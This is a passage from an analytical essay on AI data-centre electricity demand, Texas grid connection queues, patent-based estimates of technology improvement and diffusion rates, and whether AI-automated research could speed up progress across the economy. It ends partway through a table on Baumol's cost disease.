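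Data centres as a whole have grown much more slowly. They used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2024, after five years of growth at 12% a year, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh and projects 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects slightly more, at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

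World electricity use grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall* reports that the IEA forecasts growth of 3.6% a year until 2030. That is around 50% faster than in the previous decade, which implies an earlier rate of about 2.4% a year.

| Yearly growth | Before 2025 | 2025 | Projected to 2030 |
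|---|---|---|---|
| Power needs of leading AI clusters | 100% (2019 to early 2025) | | about 90%, if the trend continues |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | | 50% | 25% |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 12% (2019–2024) | 17% | 14% to 16% |
| Electricity used worldwide | about 2.4% (previous decade) | 3% | 3.6% |

The first row measures the size of the largest installations, while the other rows measure electricity use, including that of older data centres that handle email, video and banking. Confusing the two leads to absurd forecasts. If all data centres doubled their electricity use every year from 2025, they would use about 15,500 TWh in 2030, which is more than half the world's current use and over 15 times the IEA's projection.

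### How many years demand could double

The calculation starts from AI's share of world electricity use, which was about 0.6% in 2025. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030 and to account for about three quarters of the growth in data-centre use, which implies that they used roughly 175 TWh in 2025. The world used 28,600 TWh that year, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026).

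If AI starts with a share s of all electricity, its demand is multiplied by a each year and total supply by b, AI's demand meets the total after n years:

n = ln(1/s) / ln(a/b)

If s = 0.0061, a = 2 and b = 1.036, then n is about 7.7 years. The table shows this case year by year.

| Year | AI demand (TWh) | Total supply (TWh) | AI's share | AI's increase as a share of all new supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
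| 2025 | 175 | 28,600 | 0.6% | |
| 2026 | 350 | 29,600 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 2027 | 700 | 30,700 | 2.3% | 33% |
| 2028 | 1,400 | 31,800 | 4.4% | 63% |
| 2029 | 2,800 | 32,900 | 8.5% | 122% |
| 2031 | 11,200 | 35,400 | 32% | over 400% |
| 2033 | 44,800 | 38,000 | 118% (impossible) | |

Electricity supply would become a problem well before 2033. In 2029 AI's demand would grow by more than the world's total supply did, even though AI had used only 4.4% of that supply the year before. If AI's demand doubles every year, this happens once its share passes 3.6%, the annual growth rate of total supply. From then on, other customers have to use less, supply has to grow faster, or AI's demand has to stop doubling.

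The date when AI's electricity demand would equal total supply depends much more on how fast that demand grows than on AI's starting share. If AI already used twice as much electricity as estimated here, the date would come only about a year earlier. Using the 32,402 TWh that power plants generated in 2025 as the starting supply, a figure from Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), would delay it by about two months. If AI's demand grew 50% a year, as it did in 2025, it would take about 14 years to equal supply, and at the projected 25% it would take 27.

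### Why a small share helps, and what gives way

World electricity use rose by about 830 TWh in 2025, and data centres accounted for 70 TWh of that increase, or about 8%. Data centres still use so little of the world's electricity that their demand can grow more than five times as fast as total supply without using up the supply's ordinary growth.

This works less well locally, because developers build data centres close together and electricity needs lines to reach them. When the data centres' demand outgrows a local grid, the first sign is usually a queue of new customers waiting to connect. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and an operator would much rather delay a new customer than cut off an existing one.

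Electricity prices may also rise, though the IEA has not yet found a clear link to data-centre growth, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A data centre that uses spare capacity can lower other customers' bills by helping to pay for existing plants and lines, but one that needs new lines can raise those bills if everyone shares the cost.

Supply can speed up too. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity over the next ten years, up from 5,000 in the past ten. Electricity use will grow much less than that suggests, because much of the new capacity is solar. The agency also thinks yearly investment in grids must rise by about half, from $400 billion now, to meet demand in 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) lists industry, electric vehicles and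 air conditioning alongside data centres as reasons for growing demand.

### Connection queues and the Texas pause

By July 2026, developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of large new loads to the main Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The grid's record peak demand, set that month, was 91 gigawatts. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand.

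Most of the about 427 gigawatts of data centres in the Texas queue will probably never be built. The world's data centres now total about 120 gigawatts, and the IEA expects roughly another 120 by the end of the decade. Even if companies built all of that new capacity in Texas, more than 70% of the queue would remain unbuilt.

Grid connection queues overstate demand partly because a developer can apply in several places and build in only one. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, therefore requires applicants for 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Developers also tend to request larger connections than they initially need, then fill their buildings with servers over several years. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, which is less than half of their present capacity.

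Deposits can discourage speculative requests. Most developers who wanted a place in the first group study of the Texas queue had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Colossus's hardware cost about $23 million per megawatt, so the deposit is around 0.2% of the hardware cost of a comparable project. That may deter developers without financing, but a large technology company could easily afford several places.

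On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue before any more could move forward. He said some had failed to answer a state survey about their water and power use. Developers must now also disclose their owners, tax breaks and plans to limit noise. The grid operator, ERCOT, missed its 7 August deadline for classifying projects and suspended the group study. Later that month, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reported that the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast.

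*Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) counts more than 1,800 projects in the queue. The governor's order may not cover sites that generate all their own power, or those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (National Law Review, 2026). New York had begun a year-long halt on similar projects in July (IBTimes UK, *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*). The Texas pause was a political decision, so it isn't direct evidence that the state had run out of power, but regulators would have had less reason to stop and check if the requests had been small relative to the grid.

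Waiting times show scarcity better than queue totals, because they affect projects that do get built. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, warned that large new data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection. At the 2025 growth rate, data centres' electricity use would triple in that time. Developers can usually build a data centre within one to five years, about as long as a solar or wind farm takes, but new transmission can take three to five times longer.

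### Ways round the limit

Many developers plan to generate their own power from gas. xAI used mobile gas turbines to start Colossus in 2024 and is deploying its own power for Colossus 2, a newer site in Mississippi. By August 2026, companies had plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to data centres in the United States, 11 in Canada and 4 elsewhere, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

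Far less of this is likely to open soon. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, and satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the American projects it tracked had started clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance, and an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers must therefore build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their data centres need, so 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas plants could supply about 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand. Turbines are also scarce, since orders rose by 70% in 2025.

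A data centre may get connected sooner if it agrees to use less power when supply is short. Grids are built to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new load if those customers accepted cuts of 0.25% of their yearly use, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate covers generating capacity and doesn't show whether local lines could carry the load.

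In August 2025, Google signed agreements with two American utilities to reduce some AI work when electricity demand is high. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires utilities to cut power to non-critical large loads connected after 2025 if an emergency forces the utilities to cut off customers. The IEA has suggested offering faster grid connections to data centres that agree to reduce their demand when the grid is strained. Data centres may have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which could make these reductions easier.

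Developers can also look for places with spare power. In March 2024 Amazon bought a data-centre campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with access to up to 960 megawatts. That November, federal regulators rejected a plan to expand the direct connection, after other utilities objected that their customers would bear some of the costs. Using an existing plant avoids the wait for a new one, but leaves less power for everyone else unless the plant had output to spare. Companies can also split a training run between several sites, which makes it easier to find enough power for each, though the run still needs at least as much power in total.

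More efficient clusters can do more computation with the same power. Pilz and colleagues found that computation per watt in leading clusters grew 1.34-fold a year, so if their power needs had stayed constant, their performance would have grown by about 34% a year instead of 150%. The energy needed for each AI task has fallen much faster, by at least a factor of ten a year according to the IEA, because software has improved as well as chips. But companies have used these gains to offer more demanding services, such as video generation and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

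### Cooling water

Data centres use little water on a national scale. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres for cooling in 2023, equal to about 0.1% of the country's public water supply in 2015. The local share can be much larger. In 2021, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water supplied by The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. Operators can save water by cooling with air or recirculating water, but this often takes more electricity.

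### Will power limit AI within a few years?

The argument that power supply will limit AI's growth rests mainly on the size of the largest clusters. Pilz and colleagues projected a two-million-chip cluster for 2030 that would need 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but that power would be the main constraint.

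The counterargument is that AI companies can afford to pay almost any price for electricity. At an assumed 8 cents per kWh, running Colossus at full power would cost about $210 million a year. Its hardware cost $7 billion, or $1.4 billion a year if it lasts five years. Doubling the electricity price would raise the combined cost by only 13%, so companies have good reason to pay for spare turbines instead of leaving chips idle. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, about as much as the whole world spends on grids in a year.

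When transformer and turbine factories are full, spending more can't immediately increase output, but it can pay for more factories. The IEA takes roughly this view. It thinks bottlenecks have made very fast growth less likely in the next few years, but that investment in removing them could allow faster growth after 2030. Despite the bottlenecks, its latest projection for 2030 is slightly higher than its earlier ones. The IEA's record on solar power is a reason for caution about its forecasts, though its data-centre projection for 2025 was about right.

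Power seems more likely to slow AI's growth and change where companies build than to stop it. If AI's total electricity use doubled every year, it would reach the limit by about 2029, but if it grew by 25% a year, it would not. Power is most likely to limit a single giant cluster, which needs all its power in one place.

A chip shortage could also slow data-centre growth, even where power is available. The IEA reports shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging, and expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The following data would help show whether a slowdown was due to chips or power.

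| Evidence | If power is the main limit | If money gets round it | If chips are the main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips waiting for power | growing stocks | small stocks | almost none |
| Finished sites with power but no chips | rare | rare | common |
| Extra price for power available immediately | keeps rising | levels off as suppliers expand | falls |
| On-site power plants | mostly late | mostly on time | developers postpone them |

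Companies publish little of this, but satellite images provide a partial check. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites whose estimated capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026. They should have about 50 gigawatts when complete. At their recent growth rate, they would reach that in about a year. If they take until late 2030, their growth will have slowed to about 31% a year. Some slowdown is likely because the IEA chose sites that were under construction, and many started from almost nothing.

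## Comparisons across hundreds of technologies: how far rates differ, and why

Most technologies in the earlier sections improved unusually fast or slowly, so they can't show how far rates normally differ. In IEEE Spectrum's "Moore's Curse", the energy researcher Vaclav Smil treats the 1.5% to 3% a year quoted in the first section as typical of everything outside microchips. Researchers have since compiled data on hundreds of technologies, which make it possible to test his claim.

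### Measured improvement rates

Smil's other examples include the fuel economy of new American cars, which rose from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon between 1973 and 2014, or 2.5% a year. His comparison makes the gap look wide for two reasons. Most of his slow measures are energy efficiencies, which have physical limits that don't apply to the number of transistors on a chip. He also counts solar cells and LED lamps as part of the microchip revolution rather than as progress outside it.

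Christopher Magee's group at MIT measured a wider range of technologies. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) summarises the results for 28 technologies on 71 performance measures. Optical fibre transmission of information improved fastest. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, give the range as 3.1% to 65% a year. These are continuous rates, so a rate of 65% means that performance nearly doubles each year.

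Even the slowest of the 28 technologies improved at a rate above Smil's usual range. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference. According to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017), researchers usually divide a technology's output by its price or by another constraint, such as volume. An engine's power per litre, for example, can keep rising after its fuel efficiency has levelled off.

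### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate improvement rates for almost every technology. The US patent office used to sort inventions under two classification systems. Singh and colleagues treated patents that shared a class in both systems as one technology, provided there were at least 100 of them. This gave 1,757 technologies, covering 97% of the roughly 5 million patents in their data, which run from 1976 to 2015.

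They then calculated how central each patent was, meaning how often it lay on the chains of citations that link earlier inventions to later ones. To make patents from different years and fields comparable, they measured each one against 1,000 randomly rearranged citation networks and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. For 30 technologies with measured improvement rates, average centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate. The fitted formula, leaving out a correction factor, is

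K = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

where X is a technology's average centrality and K its continuous improvement rate. A centrality of 0.3 gives about 4% a year, 0.5 gives 15%, and 0.7 gives 54%. A difference of only 0.1 in centrality therefore almost doubles the estimate.

Technologies improve by an average of 19% a year on these estimates, but a few very fast ones raise the average. More than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. The slowest is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9%. Only nine of the 1,757 improve by 3% or less, including candles, handles and clothes hangers.

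More complex technologies than these probably also improve as slowly as Smil's turbines and steelworks. The table compares some of the estimates, converted to annual rates, with measured trends from this and earlier sections.

| Technology | Patent-based estimate | Measured trend |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor devices | 53% a year | transistor density, 41% a year |
| Solid-state memory | 51% | memory per dollar, about 50% (1980–2010) |
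| Magnetic storage | 22% | disk storage per dollar, about 60% (1980–2009) |
| Lighting | 18% | light per watt indoors, 2.6% (1881–2014) |
| Combustion engines | 15% | fuel economy of new US cars, 2.5% (1973–2014) |
| Filtration, including reverse osmosis | 11% | energy used in desalination, down 5.3% (1970–2008) |

The estimates correctly put the three electronic technologies ahead of the others, but several of the estimated rates are far from the measured ones, partly because the two sets cover different measures and periods. Still, an engine that improved by 15% a year would have become more than 200 times better between 1976 and 2015, and it is hard to think of a measure by which any engine improved that much.

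The highest estimates are the least reliable. The estimate for network management software is 228.8% a year, which as a continuous rate means an almost tenfold improvement every year. Of the 50 technologies with the most patents, 11 have estimates above 65%, the top of the measured range, so these are extrapolations. One of them is liquid-crystal display design, at 128.6%, which would make a screen nearly 400,000 times better in ten years.

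Singh and colleagues point out that their distribution resembles the one Farmer and Lafond found for costs. This resemblance is weak support for their estimates, because two distributions can have the same shape even if many individual estimates are wrong. The patent data are more useful for ranking broad fields than for forecasting a single technology.

### Two classes or a continuum

A chart of the patent-based estimates of improvement rates has one peak and a long tail of fast technologies. It should have two peaks if chips and similar technologies formed a separate class. The best-fitting curve is log-normal, which means the logarithms of the rates roughly follow a bell curve. On that curve, the typical technology improves by about 12% a year, and half of all technologies improve by between about 7% and 21%. Chips improve by 36.5% a year, about three times the typical rate, whereas the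 gap is 15 to 30 times in Smil's figures.

The method may hide a gap between two classes of technology, because averaging over hundreds of patents tends to pull estimates toward the middle, and a formula based on a correlation of 0.8 makes them less precise. Rates for the 28 measured technologies also vary widely, but the sample is too small to show whether their distribution has one peak or two.

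Computing technologies tend to improve faster than others. Of the 174 technologies in the computers and communications category, 106 (61%) improve faster than chips, compared with about 6% of all other technologies. The 20 fastest all depend on software. One of them, software for controlling combustion engines, improves 176% a year, while the engines themselves improve 14%. So Smil is right that chips are a poor guide to technology in general, but no clear line divides electronics from everything else.

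### How fast technologies spread

Technologies that improve faster also seem to spread faster. Woo and Magee found this link in data on 18 US products, mostly household goods, and it was strongest early on. Videotape recorders went from 10% to 30% of households in three years, while washing machines took 26 years. Improvement did not slow when adoption did, which suggests that markets filled up before the technologies stopped improving. However, the sample contains no failures, because all 18 products eventually reached at least half of their market.

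Benson and Magee propose that a new technology starts to spread quickly when its performance catches up with that of the technology it replaces. They tested this on music and video sent over the internet instead of on discs by post. Both cases fit, but two are not enough to establish a rule.

The largest study of spread uses HATCH, a collection of yearly adoption figures that Nemet, Greene and colleagues (2023) published as the *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset*. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, took 5,990 national series from it, covering 130 technologies and 228 countries. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and dropped those with an R² below 0.95 or a steepness below 0 or above 1. That left 1,750 series from 112 technologies, or 29% of the total. (The methods section of the early, unedited version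 gives 1,555 out of 5,599.)

The median steepness was 0.16, which corresponds to a growth duration of 27.5 years. The next table gives growth durations for six categories, converted in the same way from the reported steepness.

| Category | National series | Median growth duration | Middle half of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 213 | 55 years | 40 to 88 years |
| Transportation | 164 | 37 years | 27 to 49 years |
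| Appliances | 436 | 34 years | 20 to 49 years |
| Food and health | 224 | 22 years | 11 to 37 years |
| Digital technologies | 197 | 17 years | 13 to 21 years |
| Energy supply | 341 | 17 years | 9 to 34 years |

The median infrastructure technology took 55 years to spread, as American railways did. The median energy technology spread as fast as the median digital one, so physical technologies are not always slow to spread.

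These durations describe technologies whose growth closely fit an S-curve. A technology that levelled off and then grew again, as cars did, may fail the test for a good fit, and the limit on steepness removes anything with a growth duration under 4.4 years. The measure in HATCH also varies by technology, such as market share, yearly production or capacity, so the comparison mixes the amount installed with the amount used.

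Smaller, cheaper technologies spread faster, as did those that were shorter-lived or needed less material per dollar of value. Simple technologies took a median of 23 years to spread, and complex ones 37. Standardised products took 23 years, compared with 40 for customised ones. These differences fit the contrast between solar panels and nuclear plants. Greene and colleagues had expected technologies that replaced an existing one to spread faster, but those technologies took 34 years, compared with 20 for the rest.

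Among technologies that mainly firms adopt, however, size, material use and lifetime had no detectable link with how fast they spread, so a forecaster can't assume that a small industrial device will spread as fast as a mobile phone.

Differences between countries explained less of the variation in how fast technologies spread than differences between technologies did. Technologies spread faster in richer countries, but national research spending made no significant difference, and a measure of how capable the state is explained only 2% of the variation. No combination of technology and country characteristics explained more than 32%.

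### Do newer technologies spread faster?

The date when a technology first went on sale predicted how fast it grew better than any other single numerical characteristic, explaining 27% of the variation between series. Greene and colleagues report that the median growth duration fell from 44 years for the oldest technology, from 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011. On average, a technology that went on sale ten years later had a steepness 0.02 higher. For a technology with the median growth duration, that increase would shorten it from 27.5 years to about 24.

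The comparison of 44 and 7.2 years uses the two ends of the record, where data are sparse. Half of the dated series cover technologies first sold between 1877 and 1936, and only about a quarter cover later ones. The trend is also about half as steep when each technology counts once instead of once per country.

Greene and colleagues name two biases in the HATCH dataset. It contains only technologies that reached the market and left public records, so it provides little evidence about failures. Its older technologies may also be more complex and radical than its recent ones, because digital records make it easy to track minor recent technologies. For example, the dataset includes podcasting and social media alongside canals and railways.

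Technologies that are still growing could add a third bias. One first sold in 2000 with a growth duration of 44 years would still be far from its ceiling today. Slow new technologies like this may be missing from the sample. If they are included, the fitted curves may put their ceilings too low, as happened with air travel, and so make their growth durations look too short.

The trend remains when size, material use or lifetime is held constant, so a shift toward small gadgets doesn't fully explain it. Newer technologies probably spread faster, but the sixfold difference between the two ends of the trend likely overstates how much faster.

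### Why improvement rates differ

One explanation is that some products are harder to improve because their parts depend on one another. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a product as a set of parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and redesigns it, which changes its cost and the costs of the parts that depend on it. The new costs are drawn at random, and the inventor keeps the new design only if their total is lower than before.

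Suppose every part of a technology now costs 0.1, and redesigning a part gives it a random new cost, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a part can change on its own, a redesign has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If two parts must change together, the redesign is cheaper only if their new costs total less than 0.2. The chance of that is 0.2²/2, or 2%. With three parts, the chance is 0.3³/6, or 0.45%.

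In the long run, the product's cost falls in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part, and equals 1 in this example. The number of parts in the whole product doesn't affect this long-run rate.

| Parts that change together (d) | Chance that a redesign is cheaper | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
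|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 2% | 29% | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.45% | 21% | 8 times |
| 4 | 0.11% | 16% | 16 times |

With three connected parts, each doubling of attempts lowers the cost by about 20%, a common figure in studies of Wright's law. If parts differ, the one hardest to change eventually determines how fast the total cost falls. A part that can change only together with three others will come to dominate the total cost, even if every other part improves easily. The total cost then stays flat for long periods, with occasional large drops. If several parts are equally hard to change, their improvements average out and the trend is smoother.

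*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) draws on the engineer Daniel Whitney to explain why machines that carry power have more of these connections than chips do. The machines' parts often do several jobs to save space and weight, and some have to match each other to transfer power efficiently. Side effects such as waste heat and corrosion create further connections. Software engineers, by contrast, divide programs into modules that they can change separately, and Singh and colleagues suggest this is one reason software improves so fast.

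Connections between parts can't fully explain why rates differ. If the number of attempts grows at a continuous rate r, costs in the model fall at a rate of r/(γd). Bloom and colleagues likewise divide the growth of research effort by β, so γd plays the role of β. They put β at 0.2 for chips. Since d can't be less than 1, γ for chips would have to be 0.2 or lower, so the individual parts must also be unusually easy to improve.

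The rest of the explanation may be Basnet and Magee's second cause, which is that the performance of many products depends on their size raised to some power. Chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors for decades. Doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%, but a steelmaker soon has no reason to double it again.

Research effort seems to matter little in the patent data. The number of patents in a technology explains only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates, and Singh and colleagues conclude that ideas from other fields matter much more than effort within a field. Their method partly builds in that conclusion, because it estimates the rates from citation links. The number of patents also measures how much research people have done, whereas in Bloom and colleagues' model the improvement rate depends on how fast research effort grows.

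McNerney and colleagues suggest testing their model with the charts that engineers use to record which parts of a product affect which others. The model predicts that products with more connections improve more slowly. The test is difficult because nobody can measure γ separately, and researchers have to estimate the number of attempts from something like cumulative production. The count of connections also depends on how finely the chart divides the product. For example, a car's electrical system could be treated as one part or as hundreds.

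### Do technologies speed up together?

Average rates like these can't show whether technologies speed up and slow down together. Singh and colleagues assign each technology a single rate for the whole period. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they treat technologies as independent, although the growth of one may affect another.

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer tested for co-movement more directly in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020). They sorted almost 10 million US patents from 1836 to 2017 into about 650 fields and used citations to measure how much each field draws on the others. They then compared the growth in each field's yearly patents with the average growth in the fields it cites.

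The two were clearly correlated, and the link became stronger over time. When the researchers shuffled the citation links at random, the correlation dropped to around zero. Forecasts of patenting that used the links were about 20% better than forecasts that treated each field separately, or 28% better if the forecaster knew how fast the cited fields would grow.

Their model shows how a speed-up in one field could spread to another. Suppose research effort grows by 2% a year in one field and 5% in another. In their example, the fields also grow by 2% and 5% if neither uses the other's knowledge, but by 2.75% and 4.25% if each draws half its knowledge from the other. In the second case, doubling the growth of effort in the first field to 4% would raise that field's growth to 4.25% and the second field's to 4.75%, even though effort in the second field still grows by 5%.

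In the actual data, the coefficient for these links was 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten. If every field that a technology cites grows 10 percentage points faster, the model predicts that the technology will grow about 9 points faster. But if only one field speeds up by that much and it accounts for 5% of the technology's citations, the direct effect is less than a point, even when half of the citations are to the technology's own field. A speed-up in one technology would therefore strongly affect those closely linked to it and weakly affect the rest.

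*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the text of 6.5 million patents. When neighbouring sectors become more innovative, a sector's own innovation rises fairly quickly. Stronger links between sectors take longer to have an effect, but the effect lasts longer.

Neither study proves that one field's progress causes another's. A boom in demand for electronics, for example, could raise patenting in several linked fields at once. Patents that belong to more than one field could also make those fields appear to move together, though Pichler and colleagues still found the link when they counted only each patent's main class.

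The larger problem is that patents measure inventive activity, and patenting can rise without technologies improving faster. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Magee's group in which performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially.

*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) proposes a mechanism that could also link the performance of different technologies. In its model, each technology follows a logistic curve, but growth in related technologies raises its ceiling, so one that has levelled off can start growing again. The model can reproduce broad trends in computing, but it gives every technology the same basic growth rate, so it can't explain why some keep growing much faster than others.

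A direct test would use measured costs or performance for many technologies, find the years in which each trend changed, and check whether those years coincide more often than chance would predict. It would have to treat linked and unlinked technologies separately, because the parts of a computer could easily slow down together while farming and steelmaking did not. None of these studies does this. The evidence for long-wave theory can't replace such a test, because it mainly concerns the amount installed. Farmer and Lafond's 53 cost records are a natural starting point, but they include too few long series from unrelated industries.

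## What projections of a general acceleration assume

The patent studies suggest that a speed-up in one field carries over to closely linked fields and hardly affects the rest. Projections of a general acceleration, a rise in the rate of progress across most technologies at once, assume a much wider effect. They usually start with AI and rely on five claims to extend the acceleration to the rest of the economy.

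| Claim | What must rise together | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI capability keeps rising | benchmark results and success on real work | METR's time horizons were still growing exponentially on tasks a computer can check |
| 2. AI takes over AI research | capability and the share of research that AI completes | success of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46% in seven months |
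| 3. AI progress then speeds up | automation of research and AI's improvement rate | scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, for unclear reasons |
| 4. Other fields speed up | AI's improvement rate and theirs | more scientific papers, on a narrower range of topics |
| 5. Physical production follows | improvement rates and the amount installed | electricity supply still grows by a few percent a year |

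These claims can fail separately. Someone who gives each an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 33% chance. But a general acceleration could still happen if the third claim is false, because AI that improves at its present pace could eventually become good enough to speed up other fields.

### Does automated research speed up AI?

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than people could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see AI researchers' current use of AI as the start of this feedback loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Rising automation figures are consistent with both views, because useful tools also take over a growing share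 of the work.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that a model could train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, though not in 2026. He expects this to happen first with models below the frontier, since the most advanced ones cost more and depend on the work of many people.

Under Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits how much partial automation can speed up research. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Experiments also take time to run on scarce chips, however quickly someone designs the experiments.

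Even full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because research may get harder as AI improves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses this as a ratio:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement.

The parameter β from Bloom and colleagues, which measures how fast returns to research diminish, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort is proportional to AI's performance A, which starts at 1. If performance at first grows at a continuous rate of g₀, then

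growth rate of A = g₀ × A^(1 − β)

The table starts from growth of 10% a year.

| β | Performance after 10 years | Growth rate after 10 years | Performance after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 20% | infinite |
| 1 | 2.7 | 10% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5% | 3.0 |

Growth explodes if β is below 1 and fades if it is above 1. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated β at 0.2 for chip density and 3.1 for the whole economy (3.4 in their 2017 draft), so the historical record includes both cases. The record for AI is short, and whether its β is above or below 1 probably depends on how one measures performance, as it did for chips.

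METR's finding about Anthropic's models is the most direct evidence of a speed-up, but it supports the third claim only if automation caused the speed-up. AI companies were also spending much more on chips, which could explain it instead, and a speed-up that depends on spending will end when budgets stop growing.

### Does faster AI speed up other fields?

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews a study of papers from 1980 to 2025. The study found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, and that the range of topics had narrowed by nearly 5%. The threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect, since productive scientists may also be the first to try new tools.

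Other research in that review had mixed results. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led to more work on proteins whose structure had been unknown. In drug discovery, AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and in firms that knew the field well enough to reject false leads. These findings don't show that drugs or materials now improve at a faster yearly rate.

Economists who have estimated AI's effect on productivity over the next decade expect it to be small. Daron Acemoglu put it at less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Even with the higher figure, a country that now grows at 2% a year would grow at less than 3%. But Acemoglu assumes that companies can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and people who expect a general acceleration reject that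 assumption.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories need far fewer hours of work to make each product. Musicians' wages still have to rise roughly in line with factory wages, or people will stop becoming musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of spending goes to work that improves slowly, and the economy's growth rate falls toward that work's rate of improvement. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

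How strong the effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. For two equally weighted inputs, a and b, output is

Y = (0.5 × a^ρ + 0.5 × b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and then a rises a hundredfold while b stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98

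A hundredfold improvement in half of the inputs less than doubles output. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)² = 30.25

| Elasticity σ | Output if a rises 10-fold | Output if a rises 100-fold | Output if a rises without limit | Share of spending on a after the 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | infinite | 50% |
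| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | infinite | 91% |

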